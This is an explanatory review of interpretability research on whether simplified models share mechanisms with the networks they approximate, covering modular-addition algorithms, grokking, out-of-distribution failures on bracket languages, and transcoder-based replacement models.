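cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

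For every possible answer c, it then multiplies these two values by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adds the products. This gives

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Pizza never multiplies one input by the other. It takes the midpoint between the two points:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies at half the correct angle, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle corrects both. Pizza can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within about 0.17 of cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The result is approximately

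Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the disc inside the circle, which explains the name.

For example, with p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, and three pairs have the answer 2: 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2. For each pair, Clock gives the answer 2 a score of 1, answers 1 and 3 a score of cos 72° = 0.31, and answers 0 and 4 a score of −0.81. Pizza multiplies all these scores by |cos 0°| = 1 for 1 + 1, |cos 36°| = 0.81 for 3 + 4, and |cos 72°| = 0.31 for 0 + 2.

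| Pair | Clock: score for 2 | Lead over next-best answer | Pizza: score for 2 | Lead over next-best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Both algorithms choose 2 every time, but Pizza's lead shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. If they were exactly opposite, their midpoint would be at the centre and have no direction. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but some nearly are. With p = 59 and k = 1, two numbers that differ by 29 have a factor of only 0.027. At twice the frequency, the same pair has a factor of 0.999, so a network can make up for the weakness by using several circles.

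### Two measurements

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One was a standard transformer, in which attention combines the two numbers using weights that depend on the input, so it can multiply quantities. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could only add. Both networks computed every sum correctly, so their labels matched on all possible inputs, but two measurements distinguished them.

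*Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answers' scores among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread of those scores among all pairs. In an ideal Pizza network, the correct answer's score depends only on the difference, so the measure is 0. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. The ratio would be undefined (0 ÷ 0) for an ideal Clock network, which gives every correct answer the same score, but the scores in a trained network always vary a little for other reasons.

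*Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the embeddings E_a and E_b. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so both gradients are the same and the similarity is 1. For an ideal Clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. The measured values were 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the standard one.

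This second measurement corresponds to an intervention that adds a small vector to the embedding of a and subtracts the same vector from the embedding of b. The midpoint doesn't change, so Pizza's output stays the same, but the product that Clock computes generally changes.

Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network's embeddings and compared the resulting scores with each formula's predictions. Pizza's formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and Clock's for about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken 75% for a reasonable fit. With a single circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors were concentrated at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, compared with 100% for the standard network with three.

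Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention partway between constant and standard. Those with attention closer to standard tended to learn Clock rather than Pizza, though wider networks had to be closer to standard before Clock took over. Some networks probably used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Many used neither, since only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had embeddings that met the criterion for circles. Others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those solutions largely unexplained.

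### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits compute their features differently, but argue that both use the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which the remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine a whole number below 91. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency gives higher scores to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one that scores highly at every frequency.

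The constant-attention network above used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. In a Clock network with these frequencies, the answer one above the correct one would score 0.95 at frequency 3, close to the correct answer's score of 1. But it would score −0.24 at frequency 17 and −0.03 at frequency 44, for a total of 0.69, compared with 3 for the correct answer.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the others. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks with trained embeddings grew roughly with log p. This result predicts one property of a network's internals, how many frequencies it uses, but doesn't show whether the network multiplies its inputs or averages them.

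A later paper by an overlapping group makes the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are alike. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the values that enter the first layer of hidden units after attention. They model each of these values as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts specific to the unit. They prove that if the two shifts are equal in every unit, all units with the same frequency depend on the inputs only through E_a + E_b, as in Pizza. The values then fill a two-dimensional disc. If the shifts are independent, the units keep the two points separate, which takes four dimensions.

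Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance among units with the same frequency. The Clock network therefore appeared to add its inputs too. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts in the two transformer designs also had similar distributions. The distance between them was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 between either design and a network that receives the two embeddings side by side. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

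McCracken and colleagues had already replaced first-layer units with fitted sums of waves in a and b, which contain no products, and in most training settings the networks lost no accuracy. This suggests that the transformers labelled Clock can work without multiplying in their attention layer. But Clock and Pizza are both always right, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Comparing the scores too would have made the test stronger.

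Other results in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' paper support the opposite conclusion. Zhong's two measurements still differed between the transformer designs, although their ranges overlapped and neither measurement separated every pair of networks. By the same kind of distance as before, the designs were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance, both far beyond chance. Some first-layer units in the standard transformers also contained a wave of a + b, which requires multiplication. The paper describes attention in these transformers as a weak nonlinearity, so they may do part of the multiplication that Clock requires.

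The two groups also define the algorithms differently. Zhong and colleagues identify Pizza by its pattern of output scores, because several circuits can produce that pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the shape of the first hidden layer. A network could add its inputs at that layer, as Pizza does, and still process the result so that its scores depend little on the distance between the inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would call this a Pizza network, while Zhong and colleagues would call it a Clock network.

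Whether Clock and Pizza use the same mechanism depends on which quantities are supposed to correspond. If they are the waves of a, b and a + b, the two belong to one family. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe that family as different ways of mapping a pair of points on circles to the circle of answers, but any correct network with circular inputs and outputs has to do this. If the way the two inputs combine must also correspond, the measurements still show a difference. The evidence for shared features, and probably for a similar first layer, is stronger than the evidence for a shared readout.

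### Kernel machines that learn features

A model need not be a neural network to find periodic features. A kernel machine can do so too if its kernel changes between fits. Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced a method for doing so, the recursive feature machine, and Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, applied it to modular arithmetic. The kernel contains a matrix M that sets how much each direction of the input counts, as in k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)². M starts as the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The method then repeats two steps:

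1. Fit a kernel machine f to the training data using the current M.
2. Replace M with the square root of G, where G is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs.

G is the *average gradient outer product*. It uses gradients with respect to the input, whereas the tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights. G is large in directions where changing the input changes the output a lot. If the first fit gives f(x) = 2x₁ for inputs with two coordinates, then G = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and the new M is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], so the next kernel does not depend on x₂. When f has several outputs, G is the sum of their contributions.

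Mallinar and colleagues used p = 61 and encoded each number as a list of 61 entries with a single 1, so the encoding doesn't indicate that 3 is closer to 4 than to 50. The machine fitted the training sums perfectly in every round. For about the first eight rounds, its accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero and its test loss didn't improve, but a few rounds later it answered all of them correctly.

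During the flat period, M was already changing. The part of M that links the entries for a to those for b gradually became striped, until each row was nearly a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant. Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix gives another wave of the same frequency, so the matrix acts on each frequency separately. The machine had therefore learned periodic features without hidden units or weights trained by gradient descent.

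Networks with one hidden layer developed the same stripes in W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units. Mallinar and colleagues found that on four arithmetic tasks, this matrix had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of the network's own G. For multiplication and division, the stripes appeared only after the researchers reordered the numbers so that multiplication became addition.

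They also tested whether such features are enough to learn the task. They transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix and then fitted an ordinary kernel machine with a fixed kernel. It learned modular addition and did better than the machines that had to learn the features themselves. The transformation also helped neural networks trained on 17.5% of all sums. With transformed inputs, they reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, but with the original inputs they hadn't reached it after 3,000. This is good evidence that periodic features matter causally for learning the task in both kinds of model.

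The evidence for a shared readout is weaker. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes the same function as Nanda's algorithm, which is Clock with every frequency included. But the proof gives each answer its own matrix, while the actual method uses a single matrix for all answers. The proof also assumes that the machine has trained on every possible sum, leaving none unseen.

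A machine with this quadratic kernel can represent any table of scores for the 3,721 pairs, because each pair of numbers has its own product of input entries. It could produce Clock's scores, Pizza's or others, and finding circulant features doesn't show which it produces. One way to find out would be to measure Zhong's distance irrelevance, which needs only the scores of correct answers.

### Delayed generalisation

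Networks trained on modular arithmetic show a similar delay, called *grokking*. They often answer all the training sums correctly long before they suddenly improve on new ones. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explained this as a move from lazy training to feature learning. On this account, a network first fits the training data in the lazy regime and generalises only after it learns better features. If so, a fixed kernel could match the network early in training but not later.

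Mallinar and colleagues dispute this as a general explanation. Their kernel machine shows the same delay, yet its features improve steadily from the start, with no frozen phase, so a sudden improvement doesn't require a move out of lazy training. This doesn't rule out such a move in particular networks. In their networks, G also became more like its final form almost from the beginning, but when the networks learned addition or subtraction, their features became closer to circulant only after a delay.

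More recent work describes what changes inside networks during the delay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each hidden unit, and that the starting weights determine which one wins. A penalty on large weights later removes the remnants of the losing frequencies. That removal can't explain the delay in the kernel machine, which has no such penalty. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that this type of analysis assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights. Showing that periodic features can solve the task doesn't explain why training finds them, so the paper tries to derive them from the training data.

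*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that a network can contain much of the solution while still failing at the task. The experimenters trained networks on modular addition with so many wrong labels that the networks never generalised. The hidden units still had input weights close to square waves, and their phases mostly had the relation that addition requires, with the output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases. When the experimenters built idealised networks from these phases, those networks reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the original networks.

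Given those accuracies, an idealised network and its original can give the same answer on at most 4.6% of inputs. Yet they share the phases on which the idealised network's success depends. The idealised network is not a faithful copy of the original, because the experimenters supplied the clean waves. But comparing only their outputs would have missed the features they share.

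## Simplified transformers that fail on new inputs

Most tasks have far more possible inputs than modular addition, so researchers can compare two models only on a sample, usually of inputs like those in the training set. Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that an approximation can match a transformer closely on inputs like these but much less closely on new kinds of input. They made each approximation by simplifying vectors inside the transformer and leaving the rest unchanged. An approximation built this way seems more likely to share the original's mechanism than a kernel machine fitted from outside the model.

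### Bracket languages

A *bracket language*, or Dyck language, consists of strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. For example, `([]{})` is valid, but `([)]` isn't because its pairs cross. The depth of a string is the largest number of brackets open at once, which is 2 for `([]{})`. Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck-(20,10), which has 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10.

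The transformer reads a string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. After `([]{`, the only closing bracket allowed is `}`, because the curly bracket is the most recent one still open. The transformer can use attention to find that bracket. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to, then scores each of those positions by the dot product of its key with the query. It exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total to get weights that sum to 1, which determine how much information it takes from each position.

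A training input might be `([]{})`. The string `{()[]}` has the same structure with different bracket types. A structurally new input has a pattern of opening and closing brackets that never occurs in the training set. A more deeply nested input might open 11 brackets before closing any, as in `([{([{([{([])}])}])}])`. The same rule for matching brackets applies to all of these strings.

### Two opposite failures

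Friedman and colleagues ran a transformer on 1,000 training sequences and recorded its internal vectors in order to simplify it. One method, singular value decomposition, keeps only the directions in which the recorded vectors vary most. Another, k-means clustering, groups the vectors and replaces each one with the centre of the nearest group. A third, one-hot attention, puts all the attention weight on the highest-scoring position.

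One measure was how often the approximation and the original model made the same prediction on the same input, rather than whether they were equally accurate overall. Another was how far their attention patterns diverged. Attention patterns are an intermediate step in the computation, so comparing them can reveal a difference between the models even when their predictions match.

On familiar kinds of bracket string, keeping only four dimensions gave nearly 100% agreement with the original model. Agreement was lower on tests of generalisation, where the original sometimes handled new strings correctly and the approximation failed. In a transformer trained to complete computer code, simplifying one attention head gave 75% agreement on familiar code and 61% on unfamiliar code. The experiments also included SCAN, a task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences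 of actions. Some comparisons showed no gap in agreement between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The one-hot attention approximation failed in the opposite way, by generalising better than the original transformer. The original's accuracy was about 75% at nesting depths not seen in training, so an approximation that matched every bracket correctly would disagree with it on about a quarter of those predictions. Anyone who studied only the approximation would conclude that the transformer could handle deep nesting.

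One-hot attention can produce this error by removing a weakness of the original model that matters little on short strings. Suppose the correct bracket's score is 4 higher than the score of every other position. With 10 other positions, the original model gives the correct bracket a weight of e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 10), or about 0.85. With 100 others, the weight is only about 0.35, and information from the wrong positions can change the answer. One-hot attention gives the correct bracket a weight of 1 in both cases.

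### Directions that vary little in training

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplification methods discard information that matters little on the training inputs but more on others. Suppose a model computes two internal values, h₁ and h₂, and answers "yes" when h₁ + 5h₂ is positive. On the training inputs, h₁ is always 10 or −10 and h₂ is always 0.1 or −0.1. h₁ then accounts for 99.99% of the variance, and dropping h₂ never changes an answer. On a new input with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1, the original model computes −4 and answers "no", while the approximation computes 1 and answers "yes".

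Clustering can lose information in a similar way. If each cluster centre represented one depth from 1 to 10, the method would have to assign a bracket at depth 11 to one of those centres, perhaps the one for depth 10. Attention could then not tell the two depths apart, even if the original model's vectors distinguished them. These examples make the explanation plausible, but the size of the gaps alone doesn't show which lost direction caused a particular error.

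*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026), a later study of six language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, supports the premise that variance is a poor guide to importance. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions carried 90% of the variance, yet removing the variation along them barely hurt performance on a sample passage. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29.3 to 269.

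Quemy also added small vectors of equal length to the final layer's activations. The predicted distribution changed by an average KL divergence of 6.0 for vectors along the eight directions chosen for their effect on the output, 0.56 for random directions, and 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance. GPT-2 is an extreme case, however. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, the directions with the most variance were roughly the same as those that most affected the output.

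All six models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of the original. In GPT-2 small, rare words accounted for much of this requirement. Eight dimensions were enough to preserve predictions for 34% of the tokens (words or word fragments), while 39% needed more than 128. A simplification can therefore look good on common text and fail on rare words. But Quemy measured these effects on ordinary text, where the loss from keeping 32 directions is already obvious. The approximation of the bracket transformers passed the ordinary test and failed only on new kinds of input.

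*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) also finds that GPT-2 fails catastrophically when it keeps only its two leading directions. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. It reports that sensitivity is roughly uniform and concludes that importance is spread broadly. That doesn't follow, because uniform sensitivity would leave importance as concentrated as variance. Quemy's result, that the output is least sensitive to the high-variance directions, explains the failure better. The formula is still useful here because variance depends on the inputs, so a direction that barely varies in training can become important if the output is highly sensitive to it and new inputs make it vary.

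One remedy is to select parts by their effect on the output. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate small transformers into programs whose steps mirror attention and the other layers. The translation is exact if the transformer's normalisation steps act linearly, and one can then recover the transformer's hidden activations from the program's variables. The program is far too long to read, so they remove parts that have little effect on the output and replace others with simple operations. They accept the simplified program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same answers as the transformer at every position that counted in training.

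This often produced short programs, including some that count brackets, for transformers that could handle inputs longer than those in training. It did not succeed for transformers that failed on longer inputs. The programs also spread attention as transformers do, so they can represent the dilution that one-hot attention removes. The exact translation is good evidence for a shared mechanism because it specifies which quantities correspond. The shortened program is weaker evidence, since up to a tenth of its answers may differ from the transformer's, and a part with no effect on the tested inputs may affect the output on others.

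### Predicting behaviour from internal signs

Friedman and colleagues' results raise the question of whether anything observed inside a model on familiar inputs can predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings with one type of bracket as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

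All 270 transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in their training data. They were then tested on strings such as `())(`, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Of the transformers, 66 accepted every such string, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and another 18 judged them by their first symbol alone. That heuristic would fail on many strings like those in the training data, so these 18 must have judged those strings some other way.

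In `())(`, the third symbol violates the nesting rule because the string then has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that separated violating positions from the others at the end of a string, and counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings with both kinds of position. Among the 180 transformers with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. But only 68% of the transformers that rejected most of the test strings had such a head.

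The heads also helped predict the behaviour of transformers held out of the analysis. Given one transformer that followed the nesting rule and one that didn't, a predictor based on the heads ranked them correctly with a probability of 0.85. A predictor based only on the training settings did better, at 0.95. But for unseen combinations of settings, its score fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the predictor based on the heads still reached 0.73.

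To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced all the attention heads in each transformer to spread their attention evenly. Transformers with heads that always favoured violating positions became worse at rejecting the test strings, while those with *sign-matching heads* became better. Sign-matching heads favour violating positions if the last position is a violation, and non-violating positions otherwise. These heads were associated with the nesting rule but suppressed it. Changing one head at a time gave a similar but weaker pattern.

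This result depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the unfamiliar ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, flattening attention tended to reduce rejection for both types. The sign observable in advance, on familiar strings, is therefore not quite the same as the one shown to suppress the rule.

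Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model can form a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", or the main auxiliary, "does". Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences tended to move the main auxiliary on unfamiliar ones. Flattening that head's attention changed this behaviour by less than a percentage point. They present the suppression in the bracket task as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

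So an internal quantity can predict behaviour on new inputs without being part of the mechanism that produces it, because the prediction relies on a correlation across many trained models. An approximation that treated sign-matching heads as the source of the nesting rule could predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the mechanism.

### What an out-of-distribution test can establish

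In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call generalisation to new domains a "natural stress test" for interpretations. They recommend changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts fail. Bracket strings allow this because more deeply nested strings still follow the matching rule, but memorising familiar structures doesn't help a model process them.

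An approximation that computes the same quantities as the original in the same way must agree with it on every input covered by the claim of a shared mechanism. If the two clearly disagree on deeper strings, they don't share a mechanism for strings of every depth, though they could still share one for familiar strings. A network can behave according to one rule on familiar inputs and another elsewhere, as did the 18 transformers that judged only unfamiliar strings by their first symbol.

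Even in the same network, an intervention can have different effects on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In Li and colleagues' bracket experiment, flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed behaviour considerably on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. The lack of an effect on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the altered part is unimportant, and researchers who want to claim a shared mechanism on new inputs need to test interventions on those inputs too.

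Passing an out-of-distribution test is useful evidence of a shared mechanism when an approximation with a different mechanism would probably fail. If an approximation with the same mechanism would always match the original model on more deeply nested strings, and one with a different mechanism would match 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 3.33. A match then raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to about 77%. If the approximation with a different mechanism would match 90% of the time, a match raises the probability only to about 53%.

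The choice of new inputs determines which competing explanations a test can rule out. A model that rejects `)(` cannot be following the counting rule, but it could be following the nesting rule or judging by the first symbol. If it also rejects `())(`, that rules out the first-symbol heuristic. The inputs that matter for safety may be hard to find in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, discusses whether finding no "deception circuits" in an approximation would justify calling the original safe, and treats the general problem as unsolved. The question also applies to sparse replacement layers, which researchers use to make language models easier to interpret.

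No set of inputs can rule out every alternative mechanism. One procedure for the nesting rule keeps a running count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket. It accepts a string if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. Another repeatedly deletes every adjacent pair `()` and accepts if nothing remains. The two procedures agree on every string, and subcircuits of a trained network can also agree even on inputs far from its training data. Changing an internal value can distinguish the two procedures. Adding 1 to the running count halfway through `()()` makes the first procedure reject the string because the count ends at 1, whereas the second procedure has no running count to change.

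## Sparse replacements for the layers of a language model

Friedman and colleagues simplified vectors inside a trained transformer. Researchers who study language models often go further and replace parts of a model's layers with new components, which they train to compute the same outputs in a more readable way. The approximation then has to match the original at every layer as well as at the final output. This extra requirement restricts its mechanism further, but the mechanism can still differ from the original's.

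### Transcoders

Each layer of a transformer contains attention and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer that processes each position in the text separately. Both add their results to the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each position that is passed from layer to layer. The MLP's hidden units are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things.

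A *transcoder* is a substitute for one MLP. It reads the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output using many more hidden units, only a few of which are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the form

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), prediction = W_dec z + b_dec

and train it to minimise

(squared error of the prediction) + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

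Each hidden unit is a feature. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines when it is active, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, determines what it adds to the output. Without the sparsity penalty, which is the second term of the loss, the transcoder could spread each computation over many units, as the MLP does, and would be no easier to read. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features without knowing which method had produced them, and found a clear pattern in 41.

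Transcoders also make it easier to trace how features affect one another. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same position, is

(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

Only the activation depends on the input. If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1 to what feature j receives. Researchers can draw a circuit by following the largest contributions backwards.

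### The replacement model

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature often appears in several layers in a row, which makes circuits long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore use *cross-layer transcoders*. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer 3, the prediction is

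ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where a₁ holds the activations of the features in layer 1 and W₁₃ holds their decoder vectors for layer 3. Training minimises the squared errors of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty.

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens by choosing prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives a figure of about 50% for full replacement.

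The choice of tokens strongly affects such percentages. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a base model agreed with the reasoning model on 61% of tokens before the experimenters added any transcoder, because many tokens are easy to predict. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own prompts for the replacement of a small model. Its model and prompts differed from Anthropic's, so this figure doesn't show that its transcoders are more faithful.

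To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model and add a constant to each predicted MLP output to correct its error. The local model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. But this match is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because the corrections would produce it for any transcoder, even one that always output zero.

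An *attribution graph* built from the local model shows how much each token, active feature and error correction contributes to later features and to the output. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features that promote basketball.

### Changing features in the original

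Ameisen and colleagues treat such graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. They typically reverse the sign of a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

When the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The features clearly affect the ones digit, but this simple account of how they do so is incomplete.

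Across 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Part of this agreement is nearly guaranteed because, with attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from their decoder and encoder vectors. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the experiment mainly tests whether indirect effects through other features also occur.

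They also made the same changes to the internal activations of the original model and the local replacement model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often, but their responses to these changes appeared slightly less faithful. Choosing the transcoder that best matches the original's predictions could therefore mean choosing a less faithful one.

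### A transcoder that memorises an input

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how even a transcoder for a single layer can use a different mechanism from the layer it replaces. Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like early results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

The original is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two ReLU units:

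yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the original's units almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The transcoder trained on the new data memorised p using an extra unit that was active on p and output p, although nothing in the original treats p specially.

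The sparsity penalty favours memorising because the original's method needs three active units on p, whereas the memorising unit can produce the whole output alone. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The ordinary units also have to change so that they stay off when the input is p. A hand-built version shows how this can work on inputs without negative values. The memorising unit computes m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds m to each of the first three outputs. The unit for x₁ becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and the units for x₂ and x₃ change in the same way. On p, m is 1 and the other units are off, so the output is (1, 1, 1), as in the original. If x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ and x₃ are zero, m is 0 and the output is (0.5, 0, 0), which is correct.

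The outputs can differ when two or three of these coordinates are non-zero. If each coordinate is independently non-zero 5% of the time, two or three are non-zero on about 0.7% of the inputs other than p.

The *Jacobian* reveals the difference on p itself. It is a table of how fast each output changes with each input, with the derivative ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j. For the first three coordinates at p, the two Jacobians are

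original: [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

transcoder: [[1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 1]]

Each output of the original depends only on the corresponding input, whereas each output of the transcoder depends on all three inputs. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 changes the original's output to (1.1, 1, 1) but the transcoder's to (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

### Matching the Jacobian

To fix this, Olah proposes adding a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians, summed over all entries. In the hand-built example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take a great deal of computation. Multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector v and comparing the results takes much less. If the entries of v are randomly +1 or −1, the squared difference between the results is 12 when all three entries have the same sign and 4 otherwise. The first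 case has a probability of 1/4, so the average is 6, equal to the full penalty.

In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the memorising unit, but some ordinary units remained slightly distorted. A transcoder could also evade the penalty by adding units with large weights and very negative biases. These units can have large gradients even when they are barely active, so they add little to a penalty on the sum of activations. A penalty that is closer to a count of active units makes this harder.

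A perfect match may not be desirable. Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. A feature spread over ten neurons then has small side effects on the other features those neurons help represent. These effects appear in the Jacobian, but Olah thinks a transcoder shouldn't copy them.

Jacobian matching also cannot distinguish two layers that compute the same function in different ways. The copying and adding networks discussed earlier both have the Jacobian [1 1] for every input, but their hidden layers differ. The penalty works in Olah's example because the two functions respond differently to small changes in p.

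### Why matching each layer helps

Olah also gives a reason to expect transcoders to be fairly faithful. Each one has to predict the original model's activations after a single nonlinear step, so its computation can differ from the original's only within that step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory contents agree after every step are probably using the same algorithm, even though there are many ways to sort a list.

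This argument is strongest for per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP using the same input. Such a transcoder may memorise inputs, as Olah's did, but features in another layer can't do its layer's computation for it. If a model computes an intermediate result in layer 1 and uses it in layer 2, its replacement will usually have the same two stages.

Accurate predictions at every layer don't guarantee that each replacement layer computes the same thing as the layer it replaces. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* describes an experiment that removed the bridging loss from the training objective. The hidden states remained close to the target model's, but combining some replacement layers with some of the target's own made the outputs diverge much more. This suggests that the replacement layers had been compensating for one another's errors.

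Cross-layer transcoders weaken the argument further, because features in layer 1 can contribute directly to the predicted output of layer 10. The transcoder still has to match that output, but it doesn't have to compute it from the results of layers 2 to 9.

Ameisen and colleagues recognised the risk that a replacement can match a model's outputs through a different mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, which the cross-layer graph could not represent. If the original model also uses this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

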